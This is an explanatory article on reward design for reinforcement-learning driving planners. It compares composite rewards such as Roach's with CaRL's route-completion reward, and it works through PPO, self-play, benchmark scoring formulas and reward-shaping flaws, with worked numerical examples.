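# Simple versus composite reward designs in large-scale driving self-play

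## What are simple and composite rewards for a learning driver?

Reinforcement learning trains a driving policy by trial and error in a simulator, where a reward function scores each moment of driving. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a popular reward made of many summed terms failed when training was scaled up, while a reward based mainly on how much of the route the car completes produced better driving.

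A composite reward is a weighted sum of several terms, usually including some for how the car should drive as well as where it should go. A simple reward mainly rewards one thing, such as completing a route or reaching a goal, and adds consequences for infractions.

### How a policy learns from a reward

A policy is a function, in practice a neural network, that maps what the car can observe to an action such as steering or braking. The policies in this research mostly receive the true positions and speeds of nearby road users from the simulator, so they have to learn planning but not perception. After each action, the simulator moves forward by a fixed step (a tenth of a second when training the CaRL planner in CARLA), and the reward function returns a number. An episode is one run from a starting position until the route ends, time runs out or an infraction stops it.

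Training maximises the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. Jaeger and colleagues used 0.99, so a reward ten seconds away (100 steps) counts for about 37 percent of its full value. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by Apple's Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), describes a larger project, the GIGAFLOW simulator and training system. GIGAFLOW used a discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, so a reward ten seconds away keeps about 97 percent of its value. Discounting also gives a larger return to a car that makes progress sooner, so Jaeger and colleagues did not add a separate reward for arriving quickly.

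Most of the results on simple and composite rewards come from one learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between driving and learning. Several simulators run the current policy in parallel for a fixed number of steps to collect a batch of samples. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected return from each situation. PPO compares this estimate with what followed to compute each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than expected.

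The algorithm then splits the batch into mini-batches. For each one, it averages the gradient over the samples and takes one step, which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It goes through the batch several times (each pass is an epoch), then discards the data and collects new driving data with the updated policy. In CaRL's largest CARLA run, 128 simulators ran for 512 steps each, producing a batch of 65,536 samples. With four mini-batches of 16,384 samples and three epochs, each batch gave twelve gradient steps.

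Reusing a batch carries a risk, because after the first gradient step the policy is no longer the one that produced the samples. PPO limits the resulting error by clipping. Let A be the advantage of an action, and let ρ be the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A)

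With ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability more than 20 percent above its previous value brings no further gain. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

The gradient steps still have to run one after another, since each starts from the network weights produced by the previous step. A team with more computers can collect more driving, but if the mini-batches stay small, training on it takes more steps and therefore more time. Larger mini-batches let the team split each step across machines. Each machine computes a gradient on its own share of the samples, the machines average their gradients, and all of them apply the same update. GIGAFLOW trained this way on eight GPUs, each handling 32,000 of the 256,000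 samples in a mini-batch. Averaging over more samples also makes each step less noisy. A reward that works only with small mini-batches therefore limits how much experience a training run can use in a reasonable time, so the failure that Jaeger and colleagues found matters beyond the one planner they tested.

### What self-play adds

In many driving simulators, one car learns while a script or a recording controls the other road users. In self-play, copies of the learning policy control them instead. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines self-play as a setup in which every agent draws its action from one shared policy, given its own observation.

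In self-play with a shared policy, every vehicle supplies training experience. GIGAFLOW simulates 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 agents in each, and a single network learns from all of them. The traffic also becomes harder without anyone designing harder scenes. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), up to 64 agents per scene share a policy, and at first they act randomly and crash often. As the policy improves, so do the other drivers each agent faces, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum.

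The resulting sample counts are very large, but Jaeger and colleagues point out that samples from several cars in one scene may be worth less than samples from separate moments, because they resemble variations of the same sample. Also, most of self-play's successes came in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, and driving is probably not such a game.

In self-play, the reward function shapes the traffic as well as the learner. If one fixed reward made every car timid, the policy would never meet an aggressive driver. GIGAFLOW avoids this through reward conditioning. For each agent, it draws most of the reward weights at random and gives them to the policy as an input. Agents cannot see each other's weights, so each has to drive among neighbours whose priorities it does not know.

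### The simulators and their traffic

CARLA is an open-source 3D simulator with synthetic towns, in which a car drives routes of a kilometre or more and meets staged hazards. nuPlan is a lighter 2D simulator that starts from recorded traffic on real city maps and runs scenes of 15 seconds. Waymax and GPUDrive both build on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains more than 100,000 recorded traffic scenes. Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024) designed GPUDrive to run more than a million simulation steps per second. Nocturne is an older simulator that also uses recorded human driving and gives each agent a goal point. GIGAFLOW has its own simulator, with distorted copies of CARLA's maps.

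CARLA and nuPlan differ in their traffic as well as their maps. CARLA's background vehicles follow programmed rules. In nuPlan, the other vehicles either replay their recorded movements regardless of what the learning car does, or follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead.

CaRL trains one car in traffic of these kinds, as do Roach and Think2Drive, two earlier reinforcement-learning planners for CARLA. For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues randomly chose replayed or rule-following traffic for each training scene, with equal probability. GIGAFLOW, the GPUDrive agents and earlier work with Nocturne use self-play, as does the more recent system in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026). CaRL provides the most direct experiment on simple versus composite rewards,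 but because it did not use self-play, its result does not automatically carry over to systems that do. Jaeger and colleagues describe self-play as a complementary technique.

### Four properties of a reward

The labels "simple" and "composite" conflate four properties that can vary separately. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call GIGAFLOW's reward "minimalistic", although it sums nine terms. CaRL has one main source of reward on CARLA, but eleven separate conditions can reduce that reward or stop it.

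The number of terms in a reward is its easiest property to state, but it depends on how the terms are grouped. GIGAFLOW's lane term contains one formula for the car's heading and another for its position in the lane, so it could be counted as one term or two. More terms usually mean more weights to choose, and each weight sets how much one aspect of driving matters relative to the others.

Reward terms also differ in timing: some give reward at every step, others only at events such as an arrival or a crash. If all reward depends on rare events, a policy may drive for a long time before any signal separates its good actions from its bad ones. Designers therefore often add reward for intermediate behaviour, a practice called shaping. Many rewards combine per-step and event terms. Sisask and colleagues give 0.25 when a car reaches a waypoint, and 0.00025 for every tenth of a second in which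 it moves along the lane at 2.5 metres per second or more. Waypoints are on average five seconds apart at the speed limit, so the smaller reward adds up to about 0.0125 between waypoints, a twentieth of the waypoint reward.

Rewards also differ in how they combine their parts. In a sum, a gain on one term can make up for a loss on another, but in a product, a factor of zero cancels the whole reward however well the car does otherwise. CaRL multiplies the reward for progress by soft penalties, which are factors between 0 and 1 that shrink it while the car breaks a lesser rule. For major infractions it uses hard penalties, which end the episode so that the car can collect no more reward. The car loses whatever reward it had yet to collect, so a crash near the start of a route forfeits almost everything, while a crash in the last few metres forfeits very little unless the designer adds a fixed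 deduction.

Lastly, a reward term can specify what the car should achieve or how it should drive. A reward for arriving leaves the manner of driving to the policy, whereas a reward for matching a target speed imposes someone's rule for the right speed and penalizes a policy that finds a better one. Jaeger and colleagues design their reward on the principle that it should specify "what to do, not how to do it".

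Three invented rewards show how the properties come apart:

- Route reward: the car earns 1 point for each percent of the route it covers and half as much while speeding. A collision ends the episode.
- Goal reward: the car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 1 point for each collision.
- Style reward: at every step the car earns up to 1 point for matching a target speed, up to 1 for keeping to the centre of its lane and up to 1 for pointing along the lane. It loses 10 points for each collision.

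| Property | Route reward | Goal reward | Style reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of terms | One payment, two penalties | Two | Four |
| Timing | Every step with progress | Events only | Every step, plus collisions |
| Combination | Multiplied for speeding; collision ends the episode | Summed | Summed |
| Content | What to achieve, within a speed limit | What to achieve | Mostly how to drive |

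The route and goal rewards are simple, and the style reward is composite. A reward is not composite just because it is a sum or is given at every step, since the goal reward is also a sum and the route reward is also given at every step. A car that stands still in the middle of its lane, pointing the right way, gets nothing from the route or goal reward, but the style reward gives it at least two of the three available points at every step, with little risk of a collision. GPUDrive's default reward, which is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, is simpler than all three.

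### How the benchmarks score driving

Benchmarks have formulas of their own, which need not match the reward in training. Route completion (RC) is the percentage of the assigned route that the car has driven. CARLA's Driving Score (DS) multiplies RC by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. Jaeger and colleagues used the version in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, where each collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50, each collision with a vehicle by 0.60, each red light by 0.70 and each missed stop sign by 0.80. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs two red lights scores

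100 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 29.4

Multiplying penalties together does not by itself rule out loopholes. If the same car had stopped for good at the halfway point, after the collision but before the red lights, it would have scored 50 × 0.60 = 30, slightly more than for finishing. CARLA found that entrants were ending their runs early to exploit this, and it changed the formula in March 2025. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is 1 / (1 + the sum of the infraction coefficients), with coefficients of 0.70 for hitting the vehicle and 0.40 for each red light. Finishing the route now scores 100 / 2.5 = 40, and stopping halfway scores 50 / 1.7 = 29.4.

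CARLA advises against comparing scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1. GIGAFLOW's CARLA results also need careful comparison because they come from the older Leaderboard 1.0 tests. Background traffic in Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark can drive two to three times as fast as in those tests, so the two systems' Driving Scores measure different tasks.

nuPlan's closed-loop score (CLS) runs from 0 to 100 and both adds and multiplies. It takes a weighted average of route completion, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, in the ratio 5:5:4:2. It then multiplies the average by scores for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress. A car with 60 percent route completion and perfect marks elsewhere gets 87.5, but an at-fault collision can take the whole score to zero. The average builds a trade-off between progress and comfort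 into the test itself, which DS does not do, so a reward that fits CARLA's formula closely may fit nuPlan's less well.

Waymax reports collisions, off-road driving and progress separately, without combining them into a single score. For GPUDrive, Kazemkhani and colleagues report the share of agents that reach their goals.

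## Why did driving planners come to use many summed reward terms?

### Distance as the reward on an empty road

One of the first rewards used to train a real car was simply its forward speed at each step. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a two-seat electric Renault on a 250-metre stretch of private road, ending each episode when the safety driver took over. Speed added up over time is distance, so the car learned to get as far as it could before the driver had to intervene. The best version followed the lane for the whole stretch after 11 training episodes, or about 15 minutes. A car that drove straight ahead needed 11 interventions on the same road.

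Kendall and colleagues considered rewarding the car for staying near the middle of its lane, but decided against it because such a system can be no better than the human intuition behind its reward. They also saw that a car rewarded only for distance, as theirs was, may avoid difficult manoeuvres, and that as its driving improves, interventions become rarer and training has fewer mistakes to learn from. The experiment excluded other traffic. When another driver wanted to use the road, the team could cancel the episode and restore the network to its earlier state.

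Summed rewards are older than this experiment, however. CARLA's developers released their simulator in 2017 with a reinforcement-learning baseline whose reward had five terms. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give it as

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is progress along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage. Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the sidewalk and the opposite lane. Progress is still the main source of reward. Over the next few years, designers began to reward the car for matching driving behaviour computed by hand-written rules.

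### Why traffic makes a progress reward hard to learn from

On an empty road, a car that steers badly leaves its lane within moments, so the last few actions of an episode usually caused the failure. In traffic, the decisive action can come much earlier. Suppose a car at 40 km/h fails to brake for a queue three seconds ahead. At ten actions a second, it takes about 30 more actions before it hits anything. Some of them may be good steering corrections, but the crash lowers the return of all 30. Training needs many similar crashes to separate the effect of not braking from the effects of the car's other actions. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

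Braking also reduces the reward for progress immediately, while its benefit is a crash that does not happen. Learning to wait at red lights is even harder. If a light stays red for 20 seconds, the car has to choose not to drive 200 times in a row before it can get any reward for waiting. A policy that starts with random actions will hardly ever do that by chance.

Knox and colleagues give this delay as one reason designers find shaping so tempting. According to Jaeger and colleagues, four earlier projects, two of them on the racing game Gran Turismo, reported that simple rewards were no longer enough once other vehicles were moving around the car.

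### Rewards for a desired speed, position and heading

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, dealt with the delay by giving the car detailed feedback at every step. Their agent drove in CARLA from a single camera and won the camera-only track of the simulator's 2019 challenge. During training, rules with access to the simulator's true state worked out what speed, position and heading the car should have, and the car earned reward for matching them. Knox and colleagues, who corresponded with the team, give the formula as

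r = r_speed + 0.5 × r_position + 0.5 × r_heading

- r_speed = 1 − |v − v_desired| / 40, with speeds in km/h.
- r_position = −d / 2, where d is the distance in metres from the middle of the lane.
- r_heading = −|θ| / 10, but never less than −1, where θ is the angle in degrees between the car and its path. For turns at intersections, 25 replaces 10.

The desired speed is normally 40 km/h. It falls linearly to zero as the car approaches a red light or an obstacle, and returns to 40 when the way is clear. The car is therefore rewarded while it slows down, so it can learn to brake without having to crash first. The episode ends with a reward of −1 if the car collides with something, runs a red light, strays more than two metres from the middle of the lane or stops for no reason.

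The heading term was added because agents with only the speed and position terms weaved. Swinging from side to side near the middle of the lane earned them almost as much reward as driving straight. Without the heading term, the car's average angle to the road was 1.39 degrees, compared with about 0.85 for the best agents that had it.

### The Roach and Think2Drive rewards

According to Jaeger and colleagues, this design became the dominant one for reinforcement learning in CARLA. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, adapted it for Roach, which they trained with PPO. They built Roach as a teacher: it drives using the simulator's true state, and a camera-based network learns by imitating it. Its reward is the sum of five terms:

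- r_speed = 1 − |s − s_desired| / 6, with speeds in metres per second. The desired speed is at most 6, or about 22 km/h.
- r_position = −0.5 × the distance in metres from the centre line of the route.
- r_rotation = −1 × the angle in radians between the car's heading and the route's.
- r_action = −0.1 if the steering differs by more than 0.01 from the previous step, and 0 otherwise.
- r_terminal = −1 − s if the episode ends with a collision, a red light or a missed stop sign. It is −1 if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from the centre line or stays below 0.1 metres per second for more than 90 seconds.

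In the last two terms, Zhang and colleagues also penalized steering changes to stop the car from oscillating and made the terminal penalty grow with speed to discourage infractions at high speed.

For example, a car might drive at 5 metres per second on a clear road with steady steering, 0.2 metres off centre and 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) off course. Its reward is 1 − 0.17 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.68 per step. The penalty for crashing at that speed is 6, which nine steps of ordinary driving would offset in less than a second. Ending the episode is a stronger deterrent, because with Roach's discount factor of 0.99, a car that could have kept earning 0.68 per step loses a return of about 68.

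Roach's reward and its predecessor, from Toromanoff and colleagues, penalize the same errors at different rates. The penalty for being a metre off centre is 0.25 per step in the older reward and 0.5 in Roach's. The older reward penalizes a 5-degree heading error on a straight road more heavily, at 0.25 compared with about 0.09 in Roach's.

Even this reward did not give Roach all the guidance it needed, so Zhang and colleagues added an exploration loss, a hand-written rule outside the reward for which actions to blame. When an episode ended with a collision or with the car running a red light, the loss nudged the policy towards braking over the last 100 steps. When the car had got stuck, it nudged the policy towards accelerating.

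Think2Drive, from 2024, keeps the speed and position terms and adds a reward for distance. Its creators have not released the code, and their paper omits several settings. Jaeger and colleagues therefore reconstructed it, filling some of the gaps with values from Roach:

r = 1 × r_speed + 1 × r_travel + 2 × p_deviation + 0.5 × c_steer

The speed term is 1 − |v − v_target| / 7.5, with speeds in metres per second. The travel term is the distance driven in metres, the deviation term is minus the distance to the route divided by 8, and c_steer is a steering cost. The target speed is the lowest of four values: 80 percent of the speed limit, and one value each for the next red light, the next stop sign and the next vehicle on the route. The rule for these three is

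v_target = 0.8 × v_limit × clip(d − m, 0, 12.5) / 12.5

where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres and m is a safety margin of 8 metres for vehicles, 4 for lights and 2.5 for stop signs. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the target is 40 km/h on a clear road, 20 km/h when the vehicle ahead is 14.25 metres away, and zero at 8 metres or less.

Colliding, running a red light or missing a stop sign ends the episode with a reward of −1 minus the speed, as in Roach. Straying more than 15 metres from the route ends it with a reward of −1, and reaching the end of the route earns +1.

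### The case for dense rewards

The best early evidence for these designs is an experiment in which Toromanoff and colleagues fixed the desired speed at 40 km/h, regardless of what was ahead of the car. Up to that speed, the speed term was v / 40, which is Kendall and colleagues' forward-speed reward in different units. The agent kept its position and heading terms, but it had to learn braking only from how its episodes ended.

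The agent trained without the adaptive desired speed failed to learn to stop for traffic lights and pedestrians. It passed 31 percent of traffic lights without an infraction, in a town where lights were green about 25 percent of the time, and avoided 42 percent of pedestrians. The best agents trained with the adaptive desired speed passed about 98 percent of lights correctly and avoided more than 80 percent of pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues also report that the speed term helped substantially in training Roach.

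A recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025), an agent trained with a dense reward, which gives feedback at nearly every step, reached its goal without a collision in 40 percent of episodes on unfamiliar CARLA routes, compared with about 1 percent for an agent trained with a sparse reward. Combining the two rewards gave the best result, almost 50 percent. The researchers used the dense reward only to train a teacher's world model (a network that predicts how the simulator will respond), then transferred what the model had learned to a student and trained the student's driving on the sparse reward. Dense feedback was thus very useful for learning how driving works, but it was not the best target for the final policy.

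Neither experiment used PPO. The agent in *Driving Beyond Privilege* learned with a world model, and Toromanoff and colleagues used a value-based algorithm, which learns to predict the return of each possible action and updates those predictions partly from its own later predictions. Jaeger and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that value-based algorithms have more trouble than PPO with rewards that give few local hints, because PPO sums the rewards that actually followed an action. Toromanoff and colleagues also trained for only 20 million steps. Their result is good evidence that a progress reward was not enough for their method and amount of training, but weaker evidence about PPO with far more data.

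### What the added terms cost

Zhang and colleagues say the main drawback of their Roach reward is that the policy learns the mistakes of a hazard detector. The detector comes from CARLA's Autopilot, a rule-based driver, and determines the desired speed in the reward. On multi-lane freeways, it counts vehicles in neighbouring lanes as obstacles, so Roach slows down for them. After right turns, Roach tends to collide with vehicles and pedestrians on its right, because the detector covers only a sector of about 40 degrees. They suggest a better detector or, failing that, dropping the rules to "build a less artificial reward based on simulation states".

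The route causes similar problems. A path-planning algorithm sets in advance where Roach should change lanes, and the episode ends if the car strays too far from the chosen lane. Jaeger and colleagues found that Roach often collides with other cars at these lane-change points. Even when it avoids a collision, it may have to stop on a highway and wait for a gap.

A policy trained with such rules can drive better than the rule-based planner behind its reward while keeping some of the planner's faults, because it also learns from its collisions and from the other reward terms. In busy traffic in one CARLA town, Roach had a Driving Score of 96 and the Autopilot 79, although Roach's desired speed relied on the Autopilot's hazard detector. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that such rules limit a policy to the planner's performance, which is true of the habits just described but too strong for driving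 as a whole.

Added terms can also reward the wrong behaviour. Knox and colleagues cite a racing agent whose reward penalized distance from the middle of the track. Its designers acknowledged that the agent would always try to stay in the middle, even though this kept it off the best racing line. In Roach's reward, a car stopped at a red light earns 1 per step, as much as one driving perfectly on a clear road, and some Roach policies learned to wait at green lights too.

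### How common were flawed rewards?

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and were confident that 13 of them used shaping. These rewards encouraged behaviours such as staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking, not changing lanes and steering straight. Standard textbook advice is against such shaping, and CaRL's reward is based on the same principle.

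Shaping can leave the best policy unchanged. The best-known method that guarantees this is potential-based shaping, in which the designer gives each situation s a value Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the car moves from s to s′. The car gains reward by moving to a more promising situation and loses it by moving back, so it cannot accumulate reward by driving in circles. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the shaped rewards in detail, and none of the eight papers discussed such a guarantee.

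Knox and colleagues also devised a test of whether a reward ranks a car that stays parked above one that drives well for half its route and then crashes. Of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation, seven ranked the crash higher. In CARLA's 2017 reward, for example, half of a one-kilometre route earns about 500 points for progress, while the damage term subtracts at most 0.00002, on their reading of its units.

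All seven rewards that failed the test used shaping, and the two that passed did not. One of these two, for crossing a single intersection, gave +1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. But simple rewards can also fail, because the test depends on how large the penalty for a crash is compared with the reward collected before it. Under Kendall and colleagues' reward, for example, a car that covers 125 metres before the safety driver has to take over scores higher than one that never moves.

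Even the rewards that passed were lenient. For each of them, Knox and colleagues calculated the success rate p at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

If G, the undiscounted sum of rewards over a whole drive, is −5 for not driving, 10 for a successful trip and −10 for a crash, the reward favours driving once more than one trip in four succeeds (p = 0.25). The stricter of the two rewards would still have favoured driving a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

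Designers keep the collision penalty low because a new policy crashes constantly, and if the penalty is too large, the best thing it can learn is not to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but recommend starting from a better policy or raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves.

Many later CARLA projects kept the same kinds of terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that collision penalties, speed control and distance from the lane centre were among the most common, and it lists 21 papers with a steering penalty.

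Designers have mostly set the weights of these terms by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had trained an agent, looked at how it drove, adjusted the reward and tried again. A reward tuned this way may work well only with the algorithm and training length used to tune it. Knox and colleagues suspect that teams then train the final agent for longer than any of the agents they used for tuning. Zhang and colleagues published Roach's constants with a training run of 10 million steps and mini-batches of 256 samples, a small fraction of the scale later projects attempted.

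## How does a reward built on route completion work?

Jaeger and colleagues dropped the desired speed, position and heading used in Roach's reward. In their CARLA reward, a car earns points only by progressing along its route, and every other condition can only reduce those points or stop the car from earning them.

### The formula and its penalties

At each step t, the reward is

rₜ = RCₜ × (product of the soft penalties pₜ) − T

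RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car covers during that step. Each soft penalty pₜ equals 1 while the car keeps a rule and drops below 1, sometimes to 0, while the car breaks it. T is a fixed deduction at the end of the episode. Six infractions act as hard penalties and end the episode, but only two of them carry a deduction:

| Hard penalty | What triggers it | T |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The car hits any object | 1 |
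| Red light | The car enters an intersection while its light is red | 1 |
| Stop sign | The car crosses without first coming to a complete stop | 0 |
| Off road | The car leaves the drivable area | 0 |
| Route deviation | The car is more than 30 metres from its route | 0 |
| Blocked | The car stays at or below 0.1 metres per second for more than 90 seconds | 0 |

The five soft penalties cover rules that a good driver normally keeps but may break to avoid something worse:

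| Soft penalty | Factor | Duration in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Outside lanes | 0 on the sidewalk or in a lane for oncoming traffic | One step |
| Distance to lane centre | Falls from 1 on the centre line to 0 on the lane marking; switched off inside intersections | One step |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it | One step |
| Time to collision | 0.5 | 500 steps |
| Comfort | 1 − 0.5 × (number of limits exceeded) / 6 | 500 steps |

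To check time to collision, the simulator projects every road user one second ahead at constant speed, in five steps of 200 milliseconds. The penalty applies if the car's outline overlaps another at any step. The six comfort limits cover forward and sideways acceleration, two measures of jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), and the speed and acceleration of turning. A car that exceeds three of them keeps 75 percent of its reward for progress. The limits in CARLA are loose enough to allow braking at up to 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, and Jaeger and colleagues accept that the resulting driving might not be comfortable in a real car.

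The time-to-collision and comfort penalties have long durations partly because they multiply RCₜ, which is zero when a car stands still. If a penalty lasted only as long as the braking, a car that braked violently to a standstill would escape most of it. At ten steps a second, 500 steps are 50 seconds, long enough for the car to start moving again and lose some reward. The extra time also makes the penalty heavier.

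But a long-lasting penalty makes the reward depend on the past. In *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaeger and Geiger (2023) explain that a reward function is well defined only if the state contains all relevant information about the past. CaRL's policy does not observe how long a penalty will continue. Jaeger and colleagues therefore gave the critic this information, along with the remaining length of the route and the time left before the blocked rule ends the episode. The Driving Score was almost the same with these extra inputs (41) as without them (42).

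### One route with four outcomes

CaRL's training routes in CARLA are 1 km long, so every 10 metres is worth 1 point. Suppose the limit is 30 km/h, the value that applies until a car passes its first speed sign. Leaving discounting aside, four drives would earn the following totals:

- Clean drive: the car covers the whole route without breaking a rule and earns 100.
- Speeding: the car drives 200 metres at 34 km/h and the rest within the limit. The factor at 4 km/h over the limit is 0.5, so the total is 80 + 20 × 0.5 = 90.
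- Early crash: the car drives properly for 50 metres and hits something. It earns 5 − 1 = 4.
- Standing still: the car earns nothing, and after 90 seconds the episode ends without a deduction. The total is 0.

The car cannot recover the 10 points lost to speeding, because it can complete each part of the route only once. Speeding also lowers the reward per second. At 34 km/h the car covers ground 13 percent faster than at 30 km/h but receives half as much reward per metre. For any limit above 8 km/h, the reward per second on a clear road is highest at the limit, so the formula creates a target speed there. Unlike Roach's desired speed, however, the formula has no rule for how much to slow down behind another vehicle or before a red light.

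A policy that has just started training will crash soon whatever it does. With T = 1, it still earns more reward than a parked car if it covers more than 10 metres first. With T = 10, it would have to cover more than 100 metres. Jaeger and colleagues say they keep T small because a larger deduction would punish the policy for starting to drive.

Even T = 1 matters for a very poor driver. A car that stays halfway between the centre line and the lane marking earns half the normal reward, and if it also exceeds all six comfort limits, it earns a quarter. It then has to cover 40 metres before a crash to do better than a parked car. But leaving the road carries no deduction, so a beginner that steers off it keeps whatever it has earned. The soft penalties that a beginner inevitably triggers, such as comfort, must also stay above zero, or the policy would get no reward to learn from.

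Because of this leniency, the reward fails Knox and colleagues' test, which requires staying parked to rank above crashing halfway along the route. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car earns 0. CARLA's Driving Score has the same flaw. Under Leaderboard 2.0, a car that hits another vehicle halfway scores 30, while one that never moves scores 0.

### What a crash costs

Since T is only 1, most of the deterrent has to come from the progress a car can no longer make after crashing. Without discounting, a crash after 50 metres would forfeit 95 points, but the policy maximises a discounted return, so distant points hardly count. Jaeger and colleagues do not calculate how much a crash reduces the discounted return, but their settings are enough to estimate it.

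At 30 km/h a car covers 0.83 metres per step, which earns 0.083 points on a 1 km route. With a discount factor of 0.99, a long clear stretch ahead has a return of

0.083 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 8.3

A crash therefore costs about 8.3 points of progress plus 1 for T. With n steps left before the end of the route, the lost progress shrinks to 8.3 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ):

| Route left at the crash | Progress lost | Total cost with T |
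|---|---|---|
| 500 metres | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| 100 metres | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 50 metres | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 metres | 0.9 | 1.9 |

For most of the route, T is a small part of the loss from a crash, but in the last ten metres it is about half. The loss also depends on how fast the car could have continued. On a road where it could drive at 60 km/h, it would lose about 16.7 points of progress. Roach penalizes high-speed crashes more heavily by adding the speed to the penalty, and the lost progress has a similar effect here.

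T also affects the car's incentive to wait at red lights. If a light will stay red for 60 seconds, the car has to wait 600 steps before it can earn any reward, and discounting reduces the value of the whole road beyond to 8.3 × 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02 points. Running the light ends the episode, so without T it would return 0, almost the same as waiting. The deduction widens the gap to about 1 point, however long the light stays red. Jaeger and colleagues describe T as a way to rank infractions, but on this estimate it also provides nearly all of the incentive to wait at long lights.

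By the same arithmetic, waiting one second before entering a junction reduces the return by almost 10 percent, or 0.8 points. If the risk of crashing were the only disadvantage of going immediately, the policy would earn more on average by going than by waiting whenever that risk was below about 8.5 percent, a level no sensible driver would accept to save one second.

The time-to-collision penalty offsets much of this pressure. A near miss that triggers it halves the reward for the next 50 seconds, which loses about 4.1 points, nearly half as much as a crash. Waiting almost seven seconds to avoid one is therefore worthwhile. Braking hard loses much less, since exceeding one comfort limit reduces the reward by about 0.7 points and exceeding three by about 2.1. A policy that maximizes this reward will brake sharply to avoid a collision and wait to avoid a near miss. This behavior results from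 constants that Jaeger and colleagues chose, including the factor of 0.5 and the 500-step duration.

### The three design principles

Jaeger and colleagues built the reward on three principles. The total reward should be finite, the reward should specify what to do rather than how to do it, and the best behaviour under the reward should also be the best under the benchmark's metric.

A car can complete at most 100 percent of a route, so no behaviour can earn points indefinitely. Roach's reward has no such limit because it gives a car points for every step spent waiting at a red light. The CaRL reward gives nothing for the same wait, so missing a green light only delays the car's progress.

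The second principle mainly means that no rule-based planner computes a desired state for the car. The policy can choose its own lane because the car can stray up to 30 metres from the route before the episode ends, compared with 3.5 metres in Roach. Suppose construction blocks the lane for 50 metres and the only way past is through the oncoming lane. The car earns no reward while in the oncoming lane, which forfeits 5 points, but it can then earn reward for the rest of the route. If it waits behind the barrier, the blocked rule ends the episode after 90 seconds.

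Removing a rule from the reward did not always change how the policy drove. Jaeger and colleagues found that the policy mostly kept to the lane chosen by the route planner even when the reward allowed it to leave, because its input image showed the planned route as a strip to follow. It started choosing its own lanes only after they stopped drawing the strip outside intersections.

The third principle, a shared optimum, holds for a perfect drive because a car that completes its route without an infraction gets the full 100 from both the reward and the Driving Score. Jaeger and Geiger explain that this alignment is possible because reinforcement learning does not need a formula with useful gradients. A designer can therefore train directly on the quantity of interest, provided that it can be computed for each state. The Driving Score is a single number for a whole route, so CaRL replaces it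 with rewards that the simulator can give at every step.

However, the reward matches the Driving Score less closely than the principle suggests. CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0 rules also penalize a car for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle and for driving much more slowly than nearby traffic. None of the reward's eleven conditions covers either infraction, although discounting gives the car a general reason to avoid delay. The reward also penalizes exceeding the comfort limits and straddling a lane marking, neither of which lowers the Driving Score. Jaeger and Geiger note that discounting biases the solution but may be necessary for training to converge. The reward lost through a one-second delay is an example of this bias, because the Driving Score has no penalty for such a short wait.

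The CaRL reward is better designed than the Leaderboard 2.0 score in one respect, because it gives a car little reason to stop early to avoid penalties for later mistakes. Under Leaderboard 2.0, each infraction also reduces the score for the part of the route already driven, so a car could score higher by stopping early. CARLA later closed this loophole. In the CaRL reward, a soft penalty affects only the progress made while it applies, and T can take away at most 1 point. A car that has earned 50 points on a 1 km route therefore keeps at least 49 of them whatever happens next.

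### The survival bonus in nuPlan

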